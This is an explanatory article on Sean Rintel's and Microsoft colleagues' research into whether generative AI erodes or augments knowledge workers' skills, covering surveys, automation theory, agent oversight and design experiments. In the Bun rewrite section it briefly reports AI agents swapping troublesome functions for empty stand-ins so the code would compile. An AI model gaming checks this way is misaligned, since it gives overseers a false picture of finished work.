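# Sean Rintel on whether generative AI augments or erodes human skills

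## Who is Sean Rintel, and what does he say about AI and human skills?

Sean Rintel is a social scientist at Microsoft Research who studies how people work together through computers. Since late 2024 he has argued, mostly with colleagues, that generative AI can make people worse or better at thinking, and that the outcome depends a good deal on how developers design the software and how people use it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Rintel expressed a similar view on the social network Bluesky in November 2025, when he recommended a talk by his colleague Advait Sarkar because it resists "AI that thinks for us" and shows how "AI can help us think better" (seanrintel.bsky.social, 2025).

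Rintel is mostly talking about knowledge workers, such as analysts, lawyers, managers and researchers, whose jobs consist mainly of handling information and making judgments.

Sean Rintel studied conversation before he worked on AI. He earned a doctorate in sociology, specialising in communication, from the University at Albany in New York in 2010, and he lectured in strategic communication at the University of Queensland in Brisbane before joining Microsoft. On an older version of his Microsoft Research staff page, *Sean Rintel*, he lists his training as ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they are doing together. He video-recorded conversations and analysed them closely, and later added surveys and usage data to study more people than he could film.

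Rintel's earlier work at Microsoft Research dealt with remote and hybrid meetings, and it led to a project he headed called Intentional Meetings. Its premise is that many meetings go badly because people lose track of why they are meeting, and that AI might help them keep the purpose in mind. His later work on skills reflects a similar concern. Software could simply take the minutes or write the draft, but in both cases Rintel is more interested in whether people still know what they are trying to do.

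He then led the Tools for Thought project jointly with Richard Banks, a design manager. On its *Tools for Thought* page, Microsoft now describes the team in the past tense, as a mix of social scientists, computer scientists, engineers and designers. Rintel has moved to other work. By June 2026 he belonged to a Microsoft Research team called People-Centric AI, whose stated aims include "human agency and skill". By October 2026 he had written on his Microsoft Research page that he had recently started on Project Provenance, which looks at how people understand signals about the origin and history of digital content. He works in Brisbane and reports to the company's laboratory in Cambridge, England. He is also a partner investigator in an Australian Research Council centre on the quality of work in the digital age, which runs from 2026 to 2032.

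### Deskilling, overreliance and augmentation

Deskilling is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine or a new division of labour removes the chance to practise it. Overreliance is accepting AI output that one should have questioned or corrected. People often confuse the two, and an ordinary office task shows why it helps to distinguish them.

Suppose an analyst has to report on why her company is losing customers, and she asks an AI system for a first draft. The draft attributes the losses to a price rise. She sends it off without checking the sales figures, which would have shown her that most of the customers left before the price went up. This is overreliance, but it took only an afternoon and need not have reduced her ability, since she may just have been in a hurry.

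Now suppose instead that she checks every draft carefully for three years and catches every mistake of this kind. She isn't overrelying on the system, but in all that time she has never started from the raw figures and worked out for herself what they meant. When a question comes along that the system handles badly, she is slow to answer it or can't answer it at all, which is deskilling. Her junior colleague, who has never written a report without a draft in front of him, may be even worse off, since he never had the skill she is losing. Deskilling presumably leads to overreliance eventually, because spotting a bad explanation takes much of the same knowledge as producing a good one, so an analyst who can no longer produce one will start to miss mistakes when she checks.

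Augmentation means using AI in ways that leave a person better able to think or work, rather than replacing their effort. In a September 2025 blog post, *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues use a report as an example. They suggest that, besides helping with the draft, a system might point out where the sources conflict, offer other readings of the data, or ask questions that prompt the writer to look again. For the analyst, that could mean a note that the departures began before the price rise and a question about what else had changed by then, while she would still have to explain the departures herself.

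"Able to think better" could mean better only while the software is running, or better afterwards too. Sarkar and colleagues compare their ideal system both to a microscope, which improves your sight only while you look through it, and to learning algebra, which stays with you after you shut the textbook. Someone who only wants better reports can be content with the first kind of help. Someone who is worried about skills needs at least some improvement that lasts, because the worry is about what people can do without the machine. The September authors do seem to want both, since they write that such tools could "preserve and even strengthen" people's habits and capacities of mind, which is a much larger claim than that the tools improve the work.

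### What he has said, and with whom

Rintel's views on this subject come mostly from joint work. The only two statements here under his name alone are Bluesky posts of a few sentences. In the joint work, it is usually impossible to tell who wrote which sentence, so it would be a mistake to attribute every strong claim to him.

In the first of the solo posts, on 19 December 2024, Rintel announced "our short piece" in the *2025 Relevance Report*, an annual volume for the public relations industry. USC Annenberg (2024), the communication school of the University of Southern California, had published the volume with Microsoft's financial support. The school credited the essay to the whole Tools for Thought team. In its own catalogue entry, *The USC Annenberg Relevance Report 2025* (2024), Microsoft Research lists five authors (Banks, Sarkar, Gonzalo Ramos, Leon Reicherts and Pratik Ghosh), and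 Rintel is not one of them. He was co-leading the team and plainly supported the essay, but its argument belongs to those five at least as much as to him.

The team began with a homework example: a current chatbot asked for an essay on the life of Thomas Jefferson will produce a credible six-page document within seconds. But people also write to find out what they think, because putting a thought on the page makes it definite enough to examine and revise. The team described writing as an example of metacognition, the monitoring and controlling of one's own thinking. They asked when that thinking happens if software does the writing, but left this as a question for research and did not claim to have found that anyone's thinking had suffered. They were also optimistic that generative AI could help solve the problems it creates. In the Jefferson case, instead of writing the essay, the system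 could push the writer to consider other perspectives on his life or to ask what motives lay behind other people's accounts of him.

Rintel's own summary was shorter. Posting as seanrintel.bsky.social, he wrote that the next challenge for "responsible AI" is to develop systems that "protect and augment human judgement". Responsible AI is the industry's name for its efforts to keep AI fair, safe and accountable. Including the loss of judgment in those efforts implies that developers have to answer for it, as they do for bias or breaches of privacy, and that users shouldn't be left to deal with it by themselves. A system could protect judgment by leaving people alone to exercise it, but augmenting it requires leaving them better off than before. The same two verbs appeared four months later in the title of a workshop that the team helped to organise, on "understanding, protecting, and augmenting"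 human cognition.

That workshop took place at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Rintel and five colleagues announced it, along with other work, in an April 2025 Microsoft Research blog post, *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025). Rintel is the first author, which makes the post the best single guide to his full argument. *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* draws mainly on a survey of 319 knowledge workers and reports only what they said about their own effort. Respondents said that using AI led them to put less effort into critical thinking on routine, low-stakes tasks when they had little time, but more on tasks where accuracy mattered a great deal. They also said that more of their effort went into checking information, fitting AI output into their own work, and "task stewardship", which means guiding and overseeing a task that AI carries out while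 remaining responsible for the result.

In the April post, Rintel and his colleagues at Microsoft Research discuss skills as something to build and do not describe anyone losing them. They recommend that AI tools encourage "awareness, motivation, and skill development", for example by explaining their reasoning, offering critiques, or prompting people about things they have overlooked. They want people to treat AI as a "thought partner" that can also act as a "provocateur", and they had built prototypes to do this, including one that asks investors to set out their own reasoning before it comments. They add that "the mindsets of knowledge workers" have to change as well as the technology, which makes users partly responsible. On this account, even a well-designed tool will not do much good for someone who only wants to get the work finished.

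The September post, published five months later, has a different tone. It has eight authors, with Sarkar first and Rintel second, and opens with an office worker who lets AI summarise the morning's email, draft the report, analyse the data and make the slides, and then wonders what is left. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that research in the field points both ways, but they are troubled by findings that knowledge workers who use generative AI can end up with less varied ideas, think less hard about whether the work is right, and remember less of what they have read or written. They say that people may get the job done faster "at the risk of weakening our cognitive 'muscles'", and that if we let AI think for us we risk "hollowing out the very skills that make progress possible".

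The claim in April was about less effort, but by September it had become one about weaker ability, which is a separate claim. Someone who takes the lift makes less effort than someone who climbs the stairs, but whether their legs get weaker depends on how often they take it and what else they do during the week. The muscle metaphor makes the second claim seem to follow from the first, because everyone knows that unused muscles waste. Mental skills may well behave the same way, but reports of effort on particular tasks can't show that. One would have to follow people over time and test what they can do without the software. Of the findings on the September list, the one about retention comes closest, because it concerns what people retain after the task is over. Even so, someone who forgets a report they barely wrote may still be able to write reports.

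The September post is hedged throughout. It describes risks and possibilities, and it repeats the April finding that people check more carefully when the stakes are high. The gloomy sentence about hollowed-out skills is half of a conditional. In the other half, workers become "more creative, more reflective, and more capable" if developers design AI to think with people. The post also came out shortly before Sarkar's talk at TEDAI Vienna, a TED-branded conference on AI, which probably explains some of the change in tone. Its two most quotable phrases (the worker as a "professional validator of robots' opinions", and "intellectual tourists" who visit ideas without living in them) are Sarkar's, as the post makes clear. So it would be a stretch to conclude that Rintel's view had hardened between the spring and the autumn.

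Rintel did endorse the talk. On 13 November 2025 he told his followers on Bluesky to take fifteen minutes to watch the video, which he called "thoughtful, amusing, and hopeful". Sarkar (2025) also published an annotated text of the talk, *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*. The recommendation does not mean Rintel agrees with every line, but he evidently did not think his colleague had overstated the case.

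In December 2025 Microsoft published its *New Future of Work Report 2025*, the latest in a series on how work is changing, with Rintel as the seventh of 54 authors. He and nine of his co-authors also signed a blog post about the series, listed in Microsoft's *News & features* as "AI is driving rapid change, uneven benefits". That title sounds much like him, but a report with 54 authors is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about skills.

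## What happens to people's thinking when AI does the task?

Rintel's main published evidence on this question is the survey of 319 knowledge workers that he and his colleagues summarised in their April 2025 post. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), presented at the CHI conference that month, reports the survey in full. Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University is the first of the paper's seven authors, and Rintel is the fifth.

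### The survey

Lee and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. Of the participants, 97% used ChatGPT and 72% were under 35. Each person described three occasions on which they had used AI for work. After discarding vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples, including one from a teacher who wanted a picture about hand-washing and one from a lawyer looking for laws relevant to a case.

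The researchers measured critical thinking in two ways. For each example, people answered yes or no to whether they had "ever done any reflective/critical thinking" while doing that task with AI. They also said whether each of six mental activities took more or less effort with AI than without it. The activities came from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning objectives. People also gave separate ratings from 1 to 5 for how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what the AI produced.

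People answered yes for 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Because the question included the word "ever", a single second look at a draft would count as a yes, so the no answers for the other 41% are perhaps more informative.

Lee and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to an answer while holding the other measured factors constant. Confidence in the AI had a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds (p < 0.001), meaning that each extra point of confidence roughly halved the odds of reporting critical thinking. With one extra point, someone with a 60% chance of reporting it would drop to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself (0.26, p = 0.026) or in evaluating the output (0.31, p = 0.046) raised the odds by about a third. People who generally reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking (0.52 for each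 standard deviation, p < 0.001). The type of task made no detectable difference.

For every activity, most people reported less effort, but the reduction was smaller for evaluation. The last two columns are based on effort scores from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more).

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI | Change in score per extra point of confidence in AI | Change in score per extra point of confidence in self |
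|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% | −0.11 | not significant |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 5% | −0.13 | not significant |
| Solving problems | 69% | 5% | not significant | 0.08 |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% | −0.15 | not significant |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% | −0.12 | not significant |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 16% | −0.23 | 0.10 |

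In April, Microsoft Research highlighted the finding that people made more effort when the stakes were high and less on routine tasks. This finding has weaker support than the results on confidence. Lee and colleagues did not ask people to rate the stakes, so they have no coefficient for them, and the pattern comes from people's written answers. Fear of a bad outcome led 116 participants to think harder. One of them used ChatGPT to write up her professional training as a pharmacist and worried that a mistake could get her suspended. Another 55 did not bother because the task seemed trivial, and 44 cited lack of time. Judging by the table, only a minority made extra effort, even in evaluation.

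### From doing the work to looking after it

Lee and colleagues also asked why each activity had taken more or less effort, and from the answers they describe three shifts in how people spend their effort. A market report involves all three. Suppose the analyst's company sells accounting software, and her managers ask her whether to expand into Portugal.

Without AI, she would spend the first few days reading trade reports and official statistics. With it, she has a market size, a growth rate and a list of competitors within a minute, and her effort moves from gathering information to verifying it. If the system gives a market size of €90 million a year, for example, she might trace the figure to its source and find that it also covers Spain. She has to know which sources to trust. She also needs a sense of which numbers are plausible, because she can't trace every figure and has to pick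 out the ones that seem wrong.

Next she asks how the company should enter the market, and the system suggests selling through local resellers. That is sensible advice for most software companies, but hers has nobody to manage resellers, and its product can't yet produce the invoices that Portuguese customers need. She keeps the price comparison, drops the advice about resellers and rewrites the rest for a finance director who will ask about costs first. Her effort has shifted from solving the problem to integrating the AI's response into her own work. The skill here is knowing her company and her readers, and understanding the problem well enough to tell which parts of a general answer still apply. Integration can also take more effort than it saves, as it did for one participant who found that making AI-written code fit with their own was "more effort than just doing it myself in the end".

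Task stewardship concerns the report as a whole. The analyst turns her managers' request into instructions for the AI, keeps the draft focused on that request and decides when it is good enough. After several rounds of prompting, she notices that a report on whether to enter Portugal has become a report on how to do it. Nothing in it is false, but it no longer answers the question. To catch this, she has to keep the purpose of the work in mind and have her own standard for what a good report contains. Lee and colleagues preferred "stewardship" to words like "teammate" and "collaborator" because a teammate would share the responsibility.

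Participants mentioned saved effort more often than new effort, so the comments don't support reading "shift" as an equal exchange of one for the other. For finding information, 111 participants mentioned the effort they saved and 56 mentioned having to verify the information. For problem-solving, 77 welcomed ready-made solutions and 19 mentioned the work of applying them. Most people probably put in less effort overall and spent some of it on new activities. Some of the work also passed to other people. The participant who had used ChatGPT for market research also wrote marketing campaigns with it, and explained that "verification and rewriting is handled by another part of the team".

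The researchers may also have nudged people towards describing critical thinking as checking, because the examples they gave of it at the start of the survey included checking the tone of an email and verifying a piece of code.

### How supervision could undermine itself

The analyst doubted the €90 million because she had built similar estimates herself. All the new activities draw on experience of the old ones in this way. If AI gathers the information and solves the problems from now on, she gets little chance to renew that experience.

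Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been watching "may now be an inexperienced one". Knowledge fades as well, because people recall quickly only what they use often, and an operator's working knowledge of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

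Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. And if a company installs a computer because human judgment isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". Her suggested remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

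How much of this applies to office work is debatable. The analyst gets some practice from reading and editing every draft, and she can stop to think without risking an accident. Researchers would have to measure whether editing maintains the skills she built by drafting. Vigilance seems likely to become a bigger concern as AI improves, since a reader who has seen fifty good drafts will probably read the next one less carefully.

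In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), with Rintel as last author, applied Bainbridge's ideas to generative AI. The paper is about lost productivity, so it isn't direct evidence about skills, but the four problems it describes overlap with the worry about skills. First, users move from producing work to evaluating it, which can be slow when they haven't thought the matter through themselves. Second, AI can rearrange the order of work unhelpfully, as when the analyst receives a finished draft before she has formed a view. Third, its suggestions can interrupt her while she is forming one. Fourth, it tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. If the system writes up the competitors, she is left with the doubtful figures, and she comes to them without having worked through the simpler material. Simkute and colleagues recommend, among other things,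 continuous feedback and a clear division of tasks between person and system.

Even a skilled person can supervise badly if she misjudges her own skill. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, including Rintel and Sarkar, argue in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) that generative AI demands a lot of metacognition. To write a prompt, the analyst has to know what she wants, which she might otherwise have worked out while doing the writing herself. To check the answer, she has to decide how far to trust the system and how far to trust herself. These decisions depend on well-calibrated confidence, meaning confidence that matches how often she is right. If she is sure she can spot wrong figures but misses half of them, she will stop checking too soon. If she underrates herself, she may accept whatever the system produces, as some of the survey's participants did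 with grammar and legal letters.

Lee and colleagues found that self-confident people think more critically, but they measured how confident people felt, which they acknowledge may not match real expertise. If a skill fades slowly, the confidence that came with it may well outlast it, and someone could then keep checking diligently while catching fewer and fewer mistakes.

### Does less effort mean lost skill?

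The survey can't show that anyone had lost a skill, because Lee and colleagues questioned each person once and did not test what they could do. They write that "Our analysis does not establish causation". Trusting AI might make people careless, but easy tasks could also explain why people trust AI and think less. Someone who asks for help polishing a paragraph may be confident that the AI can do it and also see nothing in the task that needs much thought. The researchers didn't measure difficulty, and they suggest that future studies should. They also didn't check whether the AI's output was right, so they can't separate overreliance from justified trust.

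Effort is also hard to report accurately. Lee and colleagues noticed that people sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort in critical thinking, especially when they liked the result. Even a real reduction could mean that AI supported the same thinking and made it feel easier, that AI did the thinking for the person, or that nobody did it. The person loses practice only in the last two cases. A few participants described learning from AI instead. One man studied the corrections that ChatGPT made to an important email and, by his own account, his later emails needed fewer of them.

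The researchers also concede that their participants were younger and more comfortable with technology than most knowledge workers, and that they surveyed only fluent English speakers. They want studies that give people tasks or follow them over time, as others looking for skill loss among doctors have tried to do.

Despite this caution, Lee and colleagues conclude that generative AI could lead to "diminished skill for independent problem-solving". They take the idea that abilities decline without practice from Bainbridge and a 1998 review of research on skill decay, not from their own data.

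At least one press account went much further. Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*, wrote about the survey for *Fortune* under a headline in which a "new study" warns that AI may leave our judgment "atrophied and unprepared". The phrase comes from the paper's introduction, where the researchers paraphrase what Bainbridge wrote about automation more than forty years earlier. Berger's article attributes the phrase to past findings and describes the results on confidence as associations, so the headline is much stronger than the text. Tankelevitch, who co-authored the survey, told the magazine more mildly that people who see a task as low-stakes "may not review outputs as critically".

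### Supervising agents

The survey's examples mostly involve someone reading a chatbot's answers one at a time. By 2026 many people were handing work to agents, AI systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out using other software. Stewardship may no longer describe what these people do.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, observed a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer would have passed because it fell within the margin the scientists had set. But when they examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but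 methodologically wrong". Many survey participants took verification to mean checking an answer against a trusted source, but that would not have caught this error, because somebody had to reconstruct the agent's method and know what a proper one looked like.

Reconstructing it can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, over 7,000 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The lab's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, tracking the flies' legs. He plotted the left and right front legs of a walking fly, which should alternate. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. The check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. The plot could still look normal if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

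Passi and Singh also argue, much as Bainbridge did, that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent. They differ from Lee and colleagues on responsibility, arguing that it is unfair to hold users responsible unless developers supply usable records and employers allow enough time and authority to act on them. Otherwise users become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real way to prevent. Ordinary users probably check agents less than the scientists in this lab, who examine them as part of their job.

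Supervision went well in a large software project in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he oversaw the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model worked at once, translating about 535,000 lines in 11 days and adding over a million new ones. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he is writing about his employer's product.

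Nobody could have read a million lines in that time. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, tried them on three files, and then mostly monitored the process. Separate copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and let the agents fix the code. When the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins to get the program to compile, he gave the reviewers a new rule to stop it. Before accepting the result, he confirmed that the tests, which made more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems, were actually running. By July his team had fixed all 19 things they knew the rewrite had broken.

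Kelley (2026), who leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Sumner, criticizes the rewrite in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He points out that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs that prompted the rewrite, and asks why anyone should trust them with a million lines of unreviewed code. This seems like a sound argument against relying on tests alone. But the tests weren't the only safeguard. Sumner compared much of the old and new code by eye, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued the old version.

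"Stewardship" still seems a fair word for what Sumner did. He set the goal, corrected the course and answered for the result, though he was looking after a process and saw only part of what it produced. He was also unusually well placed to do it. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a piece for the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely advises anyone attempting the same thing to have an extremely robust set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun, before AI could help him. He decided to translate everything at once because he had learned what worked from translating part of a similar program by hand. Like the operators in Bainbridge's first automated plants, he was supervising with skills he had gained by doing the work manually, so we can't infer from his success how an engineer who had only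 ever directed agents would have managed. The analyst has a further difficulty, because she can't run tests to check whether Portugal was a good idea, and it may be two years before she can judge it from the sales figures.

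## Can AI be designed to keep people thinking?

Workers in the 2025 survey said they skipped critical thinking when they saw no need for it, when they lacked the time or thought it was outside their job, or when they didn't know how to improve what the AI gave them. Rintel and his colleagues at Microsoft Research want AI tools to encourage awareness, motivation and skill, each of which addresses one of these barriers.

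In the case of the analyst's report on Portugal, the software could raise her awareness by warning her, unprompted, that the market figure may cover more than one country. It could motivate her by presenting checking as a way to get better at her job, so that it feels less like a chore. To build her ability, it could explain its reasoning, guide her through a critique of the draft and link its claims to other sources. A "thought partner" would do all of this. A "provocateur" would also argue with her at times, for instance by asking why the company should enter Portugal at all.

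Awareness is probably the easiest of these for software to supply. Motivation depends heavily on the analyst's employer, since a message about professional growth won't give her time to check figures. The team's own research complicates the advice on ability. Microsoft's project page summarises that research under the heading "AI cannot explain itself". Language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce plausible justifications after the fact, which don't reflect genuine reasoning and can lead people to trust them too much. A neat explanation might therefore persuade the analyst to stop checking. Links to sources seem safer, because she can open them.

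### Does the effort matter?

The proposal assumes that people lose something when software spares them effort. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested a version of that assumption in seven English secondary schools. Rintel is the eighth of twelve authors on the paper, which the journal *Computers & Education* published in November 2025.

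The experiment involved 405 pupils aged 14 and 15, and the researchers analysed results from 344 of them. Each pupil studied two history passages of just under 400 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil studied one passage using only a chatbot. For the other, 184 took notes without a chatbot, and 160 took notes and used a chatbot. The researchers randomised the groups and the order, and didn't tell the pupils that a test would follow. Three days later, the pupils answered 22 questions on each passage.

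The table shows how much better pupils did than when they used the chatbot alone. Cohen's d compares each gain with how much it varied between pupils. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the questions tested | Maximum score | Gain from notes without the chatbot | Gain from notes with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts from the passage | 20 | 1.92 (d = 0.44) | 0.57 (d = 0.13) |
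| Understanding that required inference | 12 | 0.95 (d = 0.38) | 0.35 (d = 0.14) |
| Free recall of anything in the passage | 50 | 1.02 (d = 0.21) | −0.08 (not significant) |

Taking notes clearly helped. Taking notes while using the chatbot helped much less, and the two gains only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040 and 0.048). This may be partly because pupils copied from the chatbot. For about a quarter of those who had both, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's text. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that later experiments could have pupils finish with the chatbot before they start their notes, or use software that blocks pasting.

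The pupils didn't see the benefit. Among those who tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning. A developer who relied on such ratings would remove the effort that helped. The pupils also showed little of the awareness that the April post is meant to encourage, since they questioned the chatbot's trustworthiness in only six of their 4,929 messages to it.

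No group only read the passages, so the chatbot may have harmed learning or may just have helped less than notes did. It was an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model even then, and nobody had designed it to provoke thought. The test covered only the passages, but many pupils had asked about things beyond them, such as why America feared communism.

### Asking people to think first

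A tool could also require the effort from its users. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two investment assistants, one of which makes people explain their own plan before it helps. Rintel and his colleagues featured the study in the April post, though he is not one of its authors.

The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. They chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. After a first round without AI, they revised the portfolio twice, using a different assistant each time. One assistant, RecommendAI, had a button that produced a list of funds to buy or sell. The other, ExtendAI, required participants to write out their intended trades and reasons, then added comments in bold to their text. The researchers instructed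 ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds. One participant had planned to buy only one of two biotech funds until reading ExtendAI's comment that the two had different focuses.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
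| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Average increase in countries represented | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

The most interesting result is that with RecommendAI, many people felt confident in decisions that later disappointed them, whereas with ExtendAI, ratings of confidence and satisfaction matched. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that this may be overreliance, or that people may have felt less ownership of RecommendAI's choices and blamed it when those choices turned out badly. One participant said he had followed RecommendAI's advice "without thinking too much about it". But another thought he had probably reflected more with RecommendAI, and a third found it more work than ExtendAI because he wanted to check every point.

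The researchers also say that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions, but their evidence is weak. The number of countries varied far more between participants than between assistants, and the balance across industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. They reported only descriptive statistics, because the study was exploratory. They measured only what people did and felt during a session of about 90 minutes, so the results can't show whether anyone became a better investor.

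Timing also seemed to matter. People benefited most from ExtendAI when they had a rough plan but hadn't settled on it. Those who had worked everything out tended to dismiss its comments, and one said that at that stage "you just want to believe in your belief". Recommendations at the very start could fix people's attention on the AI's ideas before they had any of their own. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) favours offering help between these two stages, while someone is still weighing the pros and cons.

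### Criticising the AI's own suggestions

A provocation is a short critique that appears beside an AI suggestion, and the user doesn't have to write anything. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), again without Rintel, tested provocations on 24 spreadsheet users in *It makes you think*. Participants had to shortlist charities for grants or bad films for a family movie night, and the AI suggested criteria for ranking them. Half of the participants also saw a yellow box under each criterion with a warning, for example that a larger grant might not do more good.

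People who saw provocations said thoughtful things as they worked. One realised that box-office takings measure how popular a film is and looked for a better sign of quality. Shortlists were more varied with provocations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in overall scores for reflection and trust. People who saw provocations did worse on one question, averaging 3.08 out of 5 when asked whether they had considered that the AI might be wrong, against 4.08 for the others (p = 0.039).

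That could be chance, since the researchers compared the groups on dozens of questions. If it's real, people may have assumed that a system that criticises itself has already caught the mistakes. Drosos and colleagues mention possible overreliance on the provocations themselves. They also calculate that their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect, so it doesn't show that provocations fail. Microsoft goes beyond the evidence when it says on the project page that provocations resulted in "more varied shortlists".

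Promptions, short for "prompts and options", is for people who struggle to tell an AI system what they want. It reads a request and generates buttons and checkboxes for refining the response. If the analyst asked about the Portuguese market, for example, she might get options for customer size or the number of years to forecast. According to Microsoft, researchers compared tailored controls like these with a fixed, generic set in a study of 16 people. The tailored controls made it easier for people to supply context and helped them feel more in control, but were less predictable and added to their mental load.

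People can feel in control without thinking better. The analyst might learn from the checkboxes which questions to ask about a market, or she might rely on them instead of coming up with questions herself. To find out, someone would have to take the checkboxes away and see whether she still asks those questions.

### Reminding a meeting of its purpose

The meeting research is closest to Rintel's long-standing interests. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025), with Rintel as the last of six authors, asked 15 employees of a global technology company for recordings of real meetings. In the 12 meetings they collected, people often had an agenda but stated clear goals in only four.

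The researchers then replayed parts of each person's meeting with two AI prototypes added. The passive one showed a chart beside the video, with coloured bands linking discussion topics to goals the AI had inferred. The active one interrupted with a question if nobody had set a goal in the first five minutes or if the conversation seemed to have drifted. People in the meeting could then vote on whether to stop and discuss the question.

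The active questions got people thinking about goals, and 13 of the 15 began by asking what the meeting was trying to achieve. One person decided that an issue concerned only him and a colleague and that they could settle it elsewhere. But some found the questions intrusive or felt pressured to answer. Several junior staff worried that the AI would embarrass them in front of colleagues if they went off topic.

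The chart was less disruptive, and six people said they would probably overlook it. The chart also encouraged some of the uncritical acceptance that the April post argues against. Six participants initially accepted the goals the AI had inferred and noticed mistakes only when the interviewer questioned them further, but people quickly complained when an active question was wrong. Perhaps a question is easier to doubt than a chart because people have to decide how to answer it.

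These reactions come from people who watched recordings and imagined what they would do. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because testing in live meetings raises privacy problems, and because they wanted immediate reactions without disturbing anyone's work. The method gives a good idea of what people would like or dislike, but it is less reliable for predicting what they would do, because saying "I would bring us back to the agenda" is much easier than doing it in front of one's manager.

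### Will people put up with friction?

Designers call anything that deliberately slows a user down "friction". One objection to it is that people use AI to save effort and will ignore or switch off a tool that requires more. All of the design studies provide some support for this objection. Participants called writing out their reasoning for ExtendAI "just annoying", and one person compared provocations to the warning text he was used to ignoring.

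Differences in expertise make it harder to design AI that keeps people thinking. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) look back at small trials of two tools they built at Carnegie Mellon University. ArtBot discusses paintings and might ask whether knowing that the artist worked during a revolution changes your interpretation. Privy helps developers think through the privacy risks of an AI product. People often paused to think when the tools questioned them, sometimes with mild frustration. But experts occasionally found the questions condescending, while some novices treated the tools as authorities. The researchers suspect that field-specific questions work better than a generic "Why?", though they didn't compare the two.

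In the studies, friction didn't put everyone off. Almost half of the investors preferred ExtendAI despite the extra work. Of the pupils who tried the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred it with notes and only 16% preferred it alone. People also seem more willing to think when the task matters. A participant in the provocations study said he would want to think more about a grant of thousands of pounds than about a list of films. On its project page, Microsoft accepts that "too much friction will frustrate users, while too little will be ignored" and recommends adjusting the amount.

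Moving the friction to a better moment might help too. Microsoft describes a Meeting Purpose Assistant that asks people about their goals and likely difficulties before a meeting starts, when there is no conversation to interrupt. Some of the 18 people who tried it restructured or cancelled meetings.

This still doesn't help the people who need it most. Someone who chooses ExtendAI probably already likes to think investments through, while someone in a hurry will press the button for recommendations. Optional friction may therefore mainly reach people who would have checked anyway, but a company that makes it compulsory risks losing customers to a product that just writes the report.

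### Could feedback reinforce a bad idea?

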